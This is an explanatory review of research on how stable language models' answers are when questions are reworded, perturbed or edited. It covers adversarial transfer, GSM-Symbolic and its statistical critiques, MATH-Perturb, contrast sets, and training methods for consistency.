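These figures have no baseline from repeated runs of the unchanged questions. Reasoning models can write responses of quite different lengths to the same question, so some responses would exceed 1.5 times the original length even if no text were added to the question.

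In an earlier paper, *LLMEffiChecker*, Feng, Han and colleagues (2024) searched directly for small changes that lengthen a model's output by delaying the token that ends it. If that token doesn't appear, the model keeps writing until it reaches a fixed limit. Inserting a single "b" into a German word increased a translation model's running time from 0.9 to 20.4 seconds.

### Failures that carry over to another model

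An adversary without access to a model can search for changes that make a different model fail and hope they also work on the target. In the first stage of CatAttack, Rajeev and colleagues started with 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3 had solved and found added text that made it fail on 574 of them (35%). When they gave those 574 altered problems to R1, it answered 114 incorrectly, a transfer rate of about 20%.

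The rate of valid transfers was lower. The researchers checked the problems that R1 had been marked as failing and judged that only 60% kept their original meaning. R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of those, which leaves roughly 55 confirmed failures, or about 10% of the 574. R1 might have failed some of these even without the additions, since its error rate on problems that mislead V3 could be well above 1.5%.

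Running a published collection of adversarial questions on a newer model also tests transfer. AdvGLUE, from 2021, contains altered questions from GLUE, a set of language tasks that includes judging sentiment and whether one sentence follows from another. A later set, AdvGLUE++, adds questions found by attacking open-weight models. PromptRobust, from 2023, collects changes to the instructions given to a model. A model can do well on such a collection because the old attacks don't work on it, even if a new search would quickly find ones that do.

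*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++. The combined score was 77.2 for Gemini 3, 75.2 for the open-weight Gemma 4 31B, 71.6 for GPT-5 and 61.6 for Claude 4.5. The paper doesn't report scores on the unaltered questions alongside these, so the figures don't measure how much the attacks reduced accuracy. A model might score 72% because the changes misled it or because its answers to the original questions already differed from the answer key.

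Deniz and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.9, but a version trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs scored 2.6. They describe this as a collapse of robustness and attribute it to training on another model's outputs without correcting the model's own, but the drop probably has another cause. The tasks have only two or three possible answers, so guessing would score at least about 33. A score of 2.6 suggests that most replies contained no answer the scoring program could read.

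### Worst cases and everyday use

A successful search proves that the model fails on at least one permitted version of a question. It doesn't show how many other versions fail or how likely anyone is to write one of them. If 1 in 1,000 rewordings of a question makes a model fail, a test of 24 random rewordings has about a 2% chance of including a failure, and a test of 1,000 has about a 63% chance. A search guided by the model's responses may need far fewer attempts.

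*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models without searching for changes that would make them fail. Each model was given 100 examples from each of six datasets in 24 settings, which varied the wording, the worked examples, the temperature and random added text. On IMDB film reviews, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave the same answer in all 24 settings for 81% to 94% of the reviews. If their errors had been independent across settings, that range would have been only 33% to 54%, so the errors were concentrated in a small share of the reviews.

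Across all the datasets, a model's accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in its consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness separately, because it improves as models master a task, but they acknowledge that this may not hold for strong adversarial attacks. A model can give the same answer in 24 ordinary settings and still fail on a version of the input that can be found only by searching for failures.

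Which result matters more depends on who chooses the input. If ordinary users write the questions, the failure rate over the wordings they actually use matters more. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still cause about 1,000 wrong answers in a million conversations. A spammer trying to get past a filter, or anyone else who benefits from a wrong answer, needs only one version that works and can reuse it.

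Changes chosen to make a model fail can lower its accuracy far more than naturally occurring ones. With its original settings, TextFooler made BERT misclassify most reviews, whereas real Wikipedia edits barely lowered the reading-comprehension scores of models of BERT's generation. The tasks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but each would give a developer a very different impression of how often such models fail.

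A failed search shows only that one method did not find a harmful change in a limited number of attempts. Proving that none exists requires a method that covers every member of A(x), which is practical only for small models or narrow sets of changes.

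## Do models change their answer when they should?

Language models sometimes keep an answer after a small edit has made it wrong. Models of the BERT generation often did this, and models from 2024 and 2025 still did it in some tests. Researchers often attribute this to memorised solutions, but in some well-known tests the edited questions were also harder or less clear than the originals, which weakens the evidence for memorisation.

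Edits that change the correct answer can reveal over-stability, which is a model's failure to change its answer when it should. A model fails these tests if it gives the same answer as before. Invariance tests can't reveal this problem, because a model that ignored its input would pass them all.

### Contrast sets and counterfactual edits

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed testing models on small groups of very similar questions. An expert slightly edits a question from an existing test set, usually to change the correct answer. For example, the positive review "The plot is predictable, but I never wanted it to end" might become the negative review "The plot is predictable, and I just wanted it to end". A model that treats "predictable" as a sign of a bad review will label the edited version correctly and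 the original incorrectly.

The decision boundary in the title separates inputs that get one answer from a model from those that get another. Testing a group of similar questions with different answers shows whether that boundary is in the right place, while a single question shows only which side one input falls on.

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) uses such edits for training as well as testing. In one task, a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. People revised one of the two sentences so that a different label became correct. If the premise is "A boy is kicking a ball in a park" and the hypothesis is "A boy is outdoors", changing "park" to "gym" makes the hypothesis contradict the premise instead of following from it.

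| Training data | Original pairs (%) | Edited premise (%) | Edited hypothesis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 8,300 pairs, original and edited | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |

Edited premises caused the largest drops in accuracy, probably because the models relied heavily on the hypothesis. In the original data, the wording of a hypothesis is often a clue to its label, and a simpler model that saw only hypotheses was right 69% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 44% when it was trained on both the original and edited pairs, where the same hypothesis can have different labels.

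Training on 60 times as much original data raised accuracy on edited premises by about 10 percentage points, while including edited pairs in the smaller training set raised it by 20 points. Some of the second gain may come from learning how these editors tend to make changes, since the training and test edits came from the same project.

### Scrambled sentences

*UnNatural Language Inference* (2021) tests models on natural language inference using sentences whose words are in random order. It describes three ways a model might respond to a scrambled sentence: treat it as meaningless, try to work out what it means, or answer as though the words were still in order. Models often gave the same answer as they had for the normal sentences.

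Scrambling the words in a sentence usually leaves it with no correct label, unlike an ordinary answer-changing edit. A reader can usually recover the original text when only the letters within words are scrambled, but nobody can tell from "lawyer the visited doctor the" who visited whom. A model that still gives a confident answer must be relying on which words are present, or guessing their most likely order.

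Models can learn to detect scrambled word order, but the usual training does little to encourage it. In *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023), the training data contained equal numbers of normal and scrambled examples, with the scrambled ones labeled "invalid". After this training, BERT-based models no longer gave the original answer to most scrambled inputs.

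*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) suggests that models trained on shuffled text can still identify grammatical links between neighbouring words but have more trouble with links between distant ones.

### Programming tasks with one word reversed

Ismailov and Asanova tested much newer models with edits to programming problems. For *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025), they took 50 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, and removed the examples and constraints. They then changed each description in up to ten successive steps, in one of three ways:

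- **Deletion:** remove a tenth of the words at each step.
- **Jargon:** replace an ordinary term with an obscure technical one.
- **Reversal:** replace a crucial word with its opposite, such as "max" with "min".

The researchers ran each resulting program on the tests for the original problem, so a program that passed had solved the original problem. They repeated the experiment with a neutral function name, because a name like "findMaximum" can reveal the task by itself. The table gives the share of programs that passed.

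| Change | Descriptive function name (%) | Neutral name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 85 | 65 |
| Jargon | 56 | 46 |
| Reversal | 46 | 34 |

When the description was reversed, almost half of the programs still solved the original problem. Giving the function a neutral name reduced this to about a third, which suggests that the models sometimes followed the name over the description. That isn't always a mistake, because a programmer asked for the minimum in a function called "findMaximum" might reasonably suspect a typo in the request. Solving the original problem is harder to justify when the name is neutral.

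The remaining 54% of programs may not have solved the new task. Ismailov and Asanova had no tests for the changed problems, so they counted broken programs as having adapted. Between 8% and 15% of programs failed before any edits. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the edits, and a later reversal could undo an earlier one.

The jargon results are harder to interpret. One problem asks for the number of segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of "non-space characters". The word "characters" became "glyphs", then "phonemes" and finally "morphemes", and all six models continued to split the text at its spaces. Ismailov and Asanova count this as a failure to adapt. But the spaces still divide the text in the same places, so keeping the old program is arguably the most sensible response to the new wording.

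It's also unclear how much text the deletion test removed. The researchers write that models still passed in 85% of cases after losing 90% of the prompt. But by their description, each step removed 10% of the *remaining* words, which would leave about 35% after ten steps. Either way, the models solved most problems from fragments. They may have remembered these public problems, or the function name and the remaining words may have been enough to identify the task.

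The three reasoning models among the six (o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Claude Sonnet 4) did not detect changes more often than the other three. Their programs passed the old tests 4.0 percentage points more often after jargon, while the 1.6-point difference after reversals was not statistically significant. This is a weak test of what reasoning adds, because only the two Claude versions are the same model with and without reasoning.

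### GSM-Symbolic

GSM8K's questions and answers are public, so a high score may partly reflect memory. In the Apple study *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables. They set a range for each number and added conditions to keep the problems sensible, such as requiring a whole-number answer. They then generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models on all 5,000.

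They then made the questions longer by adding clauses. One question asks for the cost of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 per minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 after that. One added clause lowers the price again after 25 minutes, and another gives a discount on bills over $10.

A final set, GSM-NoOp, contains statements that look relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. This mistake is over-sensitivity, unlike the others in this section. The table gives the accuracy of five of the models.

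| Model | Original 100 (%) | New names and numbers (%) | One clause added (%) | Two clauses added (%) | Irrelevant statement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

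Accuracy stayed close to the original level when only names changed, fell further when numbers changed, and fell furthest when both changed. Accuracy also varied between the 50 versions of the test, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B. Worked examples did little to prevent the errors on GSM-NoOp, even when all eight examples showed how to solve other versions of the same question.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models imitate solution steps from their training data rather than reason. The results for o1-preview fit that explanation poorly, since two extra clauses hardly affected its accuracy.

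### How large was the drop?

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, argue that much of the variation is what chance would produce. If a model has probability p of answering each question correctly, its accuracy on 100 independent questions has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) / 100)

For Gemma 2 9B, p is about 0.79, which gives a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points. The measured value was only 3.0. The formula also explains why accuracy varied more on the longer questions, since p(1 − p) grows as p falls towards one half.

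They also tested whether each model's average accuracy differed between the original and new questions. The difference was significant for only four of the 25 models. Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Phi-2 did worse on the new questions, and Llama 3 8B did better. The results for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B are doubtful because their scores on the new questions are identical to those of their instruction-tuned versions, down to the standard deviation, although their scores on the original questions differ. This looks like a copying error in the published table.

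The non-significant results elsewhere don't prove that accuracy stayed the same. With only 100 original questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so this test would miss many moderate drops. Across seven fairly independent models, Ivanova and colleagues found weak evidence of a general decline (p = 0.047 for the largest model in each family and 0.078 for the smallest). On GSM-NoOp, every model did significantly worse.

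In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that most of the drops are not significant under these assumptions, but reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a simple problem should solve it whatever the characters' names are, so a fixed chance of success is the wrong standard. Gemma 2 9B answered some questions correctly in their original form but failed some versions with different names.

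Ivanova and colleagues ask whether average accuracy fell, whereas this reply is about individual answers, which flipped when the names in the questions changed. Both sides can be right, because average accuracy stays the same if as many answers flip from right to wrong as from wrong to right. But flips alone don't show that a model copies memorised solutions, since a model that reasons unreliably would also flip its answers.

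### Larger numbers and arithmetic slips

The new questions also contain larger numbers. In one original problem, a child has 62 toys, but the template allows only totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made addition mistakes and used the results to estimate the effect of the larger numbers. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is almost as large as the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, but it comes from one template. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated difference was 0.8 points.

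Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that modern models can handle numbers of this size. They checked the calculations in Gemma 2 9B's written solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. In a solution with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points, but accuracy actually fell by 8. On questions with two added clauses, 97.1% of calculations were correct. Even with six calculations per solution, that rate would allow an accuracy of about 84%, twice what the model achieved, so most of its errors on those questions must have another cause.

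Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the original test on 20 of the open-weight models. Their statistical method gives each template its own level of difficulty, so it doesn't treat 50 versions of one question as 50 unrelated questions. They found a significant difference for eight models, before correcting for the number of models tested. They also confirmed that the new questions contain larger numbers.

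To measure the effect of those numbers, they added up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in a question, so each extra digit adds about one. After they controlled for this sum, the difference was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

The researchers also asked these eight models to write a short Python program instead of a worked solution, and let a computer do the arithmetic. Phi-2's drop was then no longer significant, which the researchers take as a sign that it had struggled with arithmetic. The size of the numbers didn't explain the drop for Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, and the researchers conclude that these two models probably relied on patterns from their training data.

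However, the drops in five of the eight models stopped being significant under every new prompt format, including those that left the arithmetic to the model. Changing the format may therefore have been enough to make the drops insignificant. A program also differs from the worked solutions that a model may have memorised, so this control can't separate poor arithmetic from memorisation. None of the models was recent or had more than 30 billion parameters.

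### Statements that may not be irrelevant

The significant losses on GSM-NoOp need a different explanation. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests whether the added statements were really irrelevant. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp dataset, so the study used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a distractor for each of 1,000 questions, 945 of which were usable. On these, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost accuracy much as the earlier models had.

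GPT-5.5 then judged whether each distractor could reasonably affect the answer, and accepted only 117 (12.4%) as irrelevant. One accepted distractor offers a discount for buying 50 or more items to someone who is buying fewer. A rejected one mentions that three of a basketball player's shots "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which would change his score. On the questions with accepted distractors, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses was statistically significant.

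The post concludes that the original findings no longer describe leading models. But both studies tested GPT-4o, and its performance loss disappeared too, so progress since 2024 can't be the only reason for the change. The choice of questions must explain much of it.

The result doesn't settle whether Apple's own questions were ambiguous. GPT-5.5 may have rejected the most tempting distractors along with the unclear ones, which would make the remaining questions easier. Claude Opus accepted 36% of the same distractors, and the two judges agreed only modestly. The losses were not significant with either judge's selection, although a sample of 117 questions could be too small to detect a loss of a few points. In the kiwi problem, at least, the right answer seems clear, because the smaller kiwis still count toward the total.

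### New problems of the same difficulty

Researchers can test for memorised answers more directly by writing new problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 questions in the style of GSM8K without help from language models. The researchers kept this set, GSM1k, private so that developers could not train on it.

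The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard, so Zhang and colleagues matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. People solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 of the new ones. Two models that predate GSM8K, and so could not have memorised it, also did about equally well on both sets. To remove faulty or unclear questions, a second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and 1,419 of the 2,108 problems passed this check.

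The worst-affected models scored about 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and most models in the Phi and Mistral families showed some drop. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops (r² = 0.36), as one would expect if they had seen it in training.

Memorisation therefore accounted for only a small part of some models' scores. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

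### Edits that require a new method

A model could also memorise a method and apply it where it no longer works. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. Twelve doctoral students wrote two edited versions of each. The simple edit changes the answer but not the method, while the hard edit changes as few words as possible but makes the original method fail.

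In one problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random. The probability that the three sit next to each other is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the task is to find the probability that the second presenter sits directly between the first and the third. The second presenter can sit in any of ten seats, and the other two can take the neighbouring seats in two ways. That gives 20 of the 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible choices, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

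| Model | Original (%) | Simple edit (%) | Hard edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

All 18 models did worse on the hard edits. But Huang and colleagues asked for problems that need more advanced skills, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also points out that these edits make the problems more complex. Even a model that had memorised nothing would therefore probably score lower on them.

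If memorised solutions caused the drop, it should be larger for problems from MATH's training part, which developers often train on, than for those from its test part, which they should not train on. For o1-mini, the hard edits lowered accuracy by 14.6 points on training problems and 17.4 on test problems, so greater difficulty is more likely to be the main cause, assuming that the test problems did not also leak into its training data. The results for MetaMath 13B, an older model, fit the pattern expected from memorisation. The simple edits cut its accuracy from 32.3% to 7.3% on training problems, while its accuracy on test problems rose slightly, from 5.2% to 7.8%.

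Huang and colleagues also read 20 wrong answers to the hard versions and attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors to memorised methods, compared with 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. With so few cases, the true share for o1-mini could be from about 20% to 60%. The errors also varied between attempts. When the researchers repeated the seating problem 20 times, Claude got it right half the time, and only 30% of its mistakes came from confusing the two conditions.

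Nearly all the models did better on the simple edits when they were shown the original problem and its solution. On the hard edits, this corrected some answers but made others wrong, and most models gained less than 5 points overall. Huang and colleagues conclude that the old solution misled the models. But a model can get the same prompt right on one run and wrong on another, so some of these changes would probably have occurred without the old solution.

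### Finding the cause of a drop

Lower accuracy on edited questions has at least four possible causes besides chance, and each needs its own control.

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Memorised answers or methods | Use unpublished problems of equal difficulty, or compare edits to training problems with edits to test problems |
| Harder problems | Check that people, or models that can't have seen the originals, do equally well on both versions |
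| Arithmetic slips | Keep the numbers the same size, or let a computer do the calculations |
| Ambiguous wording | Have people solve the edited problems independently, and discard those on which they disagree |

No single control is enough. Changing the numbers in a problem prevents a model from repeating a memorised answer, but it can make the arithmetic harder. A private set of new problems avoids both difficulties if its numbers are comparable to those in the original test, but it can't show which individual answers change, because the new problems aren't versions of the original ones.

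Phi-2's accuracy fell by 11.6 points in GSM-Symbolic but only 6% on GSM1k, where larger answers can't explain the drop. If the two figures are comparable, memorisation could account for about half of the larger drop and arithmetic for much of the rest. But the studies used different prompts, and GSM-Symbolic used only 100 original questions, so chance alone could explain the difference between the two drops.

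## Do larger models, longer reasoning or special training give stable answers?

Models tend to give stable answers on tasks they have mastered, and training can make them more stable under a particular kind of change. There is much less evidence that this training keeps their answers stable under other kinds of change.

### Does stability come with mastery?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that robustness emerges by itself once a model masters a task. They found that nine open-weight models gave very consistent answers about film reviews from IMDB, the dataset with the highest average accuracy (97%). Across their six datasets, average accuracy fell as low as 45%, on GPQA, and each extra point of accuracy went with about 1.05 extra points of consistency.

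High accuracy guarantees some consistency, because a model that makes few errors has few chances to give conflicting answers. On a yes/no task with two forms, a model with 97% accuracy must be consistent on at least 94% of questions. With 24 forms, the number in this experiment, the guaranteed minimum is only 28%, because the errors could each fall on a different question. The models were consistent on 81% to 94% of the film reviews, so this minimum doesn't explain the result.

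The models were also far more consistent than independent errors would make them, but that comparison assumes that all questions are equally hard. If a model instead knows the answers to a share s of yes/no questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy A is s + (1 − s)/2, so s = 2A − 1. Guesses on the same question almost never agree 24 times in a row, so the model's consistency is also about s. An accuracy of 95% to 97% then gives a consistency of 90% to 94%, close to the upper end of what the models achieved.

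The correlation may therefore arise because the questions a model knows count towards both its accuracy and its consistency. That fits the idea that models give more stable answers when they have mastered the material, but consistency is still worth measuring separately. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight models from OpenAI, were both about 94% accurate, but the larger one was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller one on 56%. Accuracy predicted consistency well across the whole experiment mostly because the six datasets differ so much in difficulty, so the correlation is little help to a developer choosing between two models for one task.

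In ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, accuracy and robustness had a correlation of 0.91 across datasets. But within one of those datasets, FinQA, the least accurate model, Llama 3.1 8B, had the highest robustness score, with 4% for accuracy and 63% for robustness. ToRR calculates robustness as one minus the average gap between a question's best and worst scores, so a model that fails every form of a question counts as perfectly robust on it.

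### Size and reasoning

Several results fit the claim less well. Larger models lost more points on MMLU when synonyms replaced words, although they also started with higher scores. GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy to neighbouring-key typos when it reasoned first, although the evidence for a real difference was weak. High reasoning effort did not change its total score on CRTBench's logic questions.

Size also helps with some errors more than others. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 13 models, from Ministral 3B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, by giving them the beginning of a worked solution to a GSM8K problem and asking them to finish it. When the given steps contained a false equation, such as 9 × 4 = 15, small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy, while larger models lost much less. When the steps contained a correct but unhelpful change of units, such as 240 minutes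 into 14,400 seconds, even medium-sized models lost more than 5%. Redundant remarks lowered the smallest models' accuracy by no more than 6%.

These changes alter the reasoning given to a model but leave the question the same, so they mainly test whether the model detects and corrects a bad step. Each type of change was tested on only 100 problems, so losses of a few points are uncertain.

### Four ways to train for stability

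The simplest method is data augmentation. A developer changes some training examples in ways that don't affect the answer, then trains the model on both the original and altered versions. But there are too many possible changes to include them all. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed each word in a film review to change to one of a few similar words, which gave the median review about 10³¹ possible versions.

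Augmentation has also given uneven results on newer models. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 comparison by Seleznyov and colleagues on 52 tasks, in which training on varied prompt formats did not consistently make models more robust to changes that preserved meaning.

Adversarial training uses the most harmful changes instead of random ones. If J is the model's loss and A(x) is the set of permitted changes to x, the aim is to choose parameters θ that minimise the average over the training examples of

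max J(x′, y; θ), taken over all x′ in A(x)

For each example, the developer searches for the altered version with the highest loss, trains the model on it, and searches again, because the updated model may have new weak points. In image recognition, gradients can guide this search by showing how to adjust each pixel slightly. As Jia and colleagues point out, this method can't be applied directly to text, because a word can't change by a small amount.

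A third method adds a penalty for disagreement. The model processes the original x and an altered version x′, and the training loss becomes

J(x, y) + J(x′, y) + λD

where D measures the difference between the model's probabilities for the possible answers to x and x′, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty itself needs no correct answers, but a model can also reduce it by giving the same wrong answer to both versions.

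The fourth method is reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The score can reward correct answers, consistent answers across different forms of a question, or both.

### Training a model to order people in a line

Jiang and Zhai tried supervised training and reinforcement learning on Qwen3.5-9B, using their questions about people in a line. Both methods used LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

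The supervised training used 45,600 questions with correct answers, about lines of at most 128 people. The questions used six relations, such as seniority, arrival order and left/right, but not front/behind. A second version used pairs of equivalent prompts, and a third added a penalty for disagreement within each pair.

The reinforcement learning used 600 lines of 16 to 128 people, and 19 relations that did not describe positions along a line. The model answered each prompt four times. A correct answer earned one point, plus up to a quarter of a point more if it agreed with the model's answers to other forms of the question. The table shows the results on front/behind for lines of 4 to 1,024 people.

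| Model | Original prompts correct (%) | Equivalent prompts correct (%) | Same answer to both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 55.6 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| Supervised, six relations | 56.4 | 55.0 | 56.6 |
| Supervised, paired prompts | 54.5 | 56.6 | 58.0 |
| Supervised, pairs and penalty | 56.2 | 54.5 | 58.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.2 | 75.1 | 73.3 |
| *Qwen3.5-27B, untrained* | 81.4 | 72.9 | 72.1 |

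All three supervised versions reached 100% on the relations they had trained on, but their consistency on front/behind stayed within about a point of the untrained model's. The first recipe didn't raise the larger Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on front/behind either.

Reinforcement learning brought the small model up to about the level of the larger one. On twelve relations that the model had not seen in training, average consistency rose from 60.0% to 83.5% and accuracy on the original prompts rose from 61.4% to 87.6%. A second run with a different random seed reached 81.3% consistency. Jiang and Zhai chose which run to feature by its consistency on these same relations, so the second run's lower figure is a useful check on the featured result.

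The two kinds of training differed in both data and budget, so this comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning is the better method. The reinforcement learning run used 19 relations instead of six, which may have made it harder for the model to learn a separate rule for each.

The gains also disappeared on long lines. With 256, 512 and 1,024 people, κ was −0.12, −0.11 and −0.20, so the trained model's answers to equivalent prompts agreed less often than expected by chance, given its rates of "yes" and "no". Training also improved repeatability more than it reduced sensitivity to wording. Agreement between two runs of the same prompt rose from 64.8% to 93.7%, while agreement between equivalent prompts rose from 57.3% to 73.3%.

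#### Did the reward for agreement help?

The bonus for agreement had no effect. The training program compared each answer only with the other three answers to the same prompt. Within each group of four, every correct answer received the same reward, and every wrong answer received the same lower reward. The bonus changed the gap between the two rewards, but the program then rescaled the rewards in each group, which removed the change. The four answers also rarely disagreed, so only 28 of the 600 training steps changed the model. The whole improvement came from those 28 updates, which in effect rewarded only correctness.

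Jiang and Zhai then redesigned the program so that the bonus could have an effect. The bonus raised average consistency by 1.8 points with one random seed and 0.2 with the other, while changing the seed alone moved consistency by 1.3 to 2.8 points. When a model's answers to a question vary, the majority answer is usually right, so in this task rewarding agreement mostly trains the model toward the same answers as rewarding correctness.

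### Does training repair the model or the score?

A model may do better after training because it has learned the peculiarities of a test. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to investigate this. They took models that did well on an original test but badly on a "challenge set" of altered questions. They trained each model further on a few challenge questions, then measured its accuracy on new questions from both sets.

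If the model now does well on both the original and the altered questions, Liu and colleagues conclude that its original training data lacked variety. If neither score changes, the model itself probably can't handle the altered questions. If the original score falls, the two sets conflict, perhaps because they contain different clues to the answers. The table shows their results for language inference models and, in the last row, a reading-comprehension model.

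| Challenge set | What it contains | Gap after further training | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | Over 90% closed | Stayed high |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | Over 90% closed | Stayed high |
| Spelling errors | Misspelt words | Mostly remained | Unchanged |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Mostly remained | Unchanged |
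| Numerical reasoning | Statements about quantities | Closed | Fell substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A distracting sentence added to the passage | About 60% closed | Fell by 7% |

The ESIM model needed only 100 examples to close the gap on numerical reasoning, which is too few to learn arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could answer more than 80% of those questions correctly. For example, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the label "neutral". On Adversarial SQuAD, the distracting sentence always came at the end of the passage, so a model could improve by ignoring the last sentence.

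The same doubt applies to the apparent successes. After 100 examples, ESIM may have learned to ignore "and true is true" without becoming less dependent on word overlap in general. A test with different irrelevant phrases could reveal this, but new questions from the same challenge set can't, because they all contain the same phrase.

These models predate BERT, but later work also found trade-offs. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) trained RoBERTa further on 100 to 300 altered questions about tables. This raised its scores on altered questions but lowered them on the original test. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) warns that such training can overfit a model to clues in the challenge set.

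An early version of Jiang and Zhai's questions accidentally listed the names at the top in the order of the line, so a model could answer from the list alone. After training on these questions, Qwen3.5-9B was at least 99% accurate on both forms, even for lines of 2,048 people. When the researchers shuffled the names, its accuracy fell to 62.3% on the original prompts and 66.1% on the equivalent ones, only a few points above the untrained model's. The earlier 99.9% agreement between forms showed only that the shortcut worked on both.

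### Correcting the average shift inside a model

Zhou and colleagues try to repair models without retraining them. Their method rests on the observation that random changes to a prompt can push a model's internal values in a consistent direction. If M(x) is one of those values for prompt x, and δ is a random change to the input, the average shift is

E[M(x + δ) − M(x)]

The method estimates this shift from clean and altered versions of the same prompts, then subtracts it from M. It doesn't need the correct answers.

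For example, suppose a model answers "yes" when an internal score is above zero. A prompt whose correct answer is "yes" scores 2, and one whose correct answer is "no" scores −4. If formatting changes lower both scores by 3, they become −1 and −7, and the first answer is wrong. Adding 3 to every score repairs it. But if the changes instead move the scores to −1 and 1, adding the same number to both can't make both answers correct. The correction can also cause errors on clean prompts, since adding 3 to a score of −2 turns a correct "no" into a "yes".

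Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested a correction that varies with the prompt, estimated by linear regression. They used three open-weight models and nine classification tasks, chosen because the models did well on clean prompts and worse on altered ones. They altered the prompts with typos, markup and unusual characters. The table shows the averages for this second method.

| Change | Model | Accuracy lost (%) | Share of loss recovered (%) | Effect on clean prompts (%) |
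|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Llama 3.1 8B | 26.2 | 20.1 | −4.9 |
| Format | Olmo 3 7B | 16.7 | 67.8 | −3.7 |
| Format | Qwen3 8B | 17.9 | 93.4 | −2.9 |
| Text | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3 | 66.4 | −16.4 |
| Text | Olmo 3 7B | 26.9 | 51.1 | −12.8 |
| Text | Qwen3 8B | 2.8 | 55.2 | −1.1 |

The correction worked well for Qwen3 8B on changes of format, but Llama 3.1 8B gained about as much on prompts with text changes as it lost on clean ones. The correction would therefore help Llama only if a large share of users' prompts contained such changes. Llama's recovery on format changes averaged 20.1%, with a standard deviation of 96.6 across tasks, so the correction probably made its performance worse on some of them.

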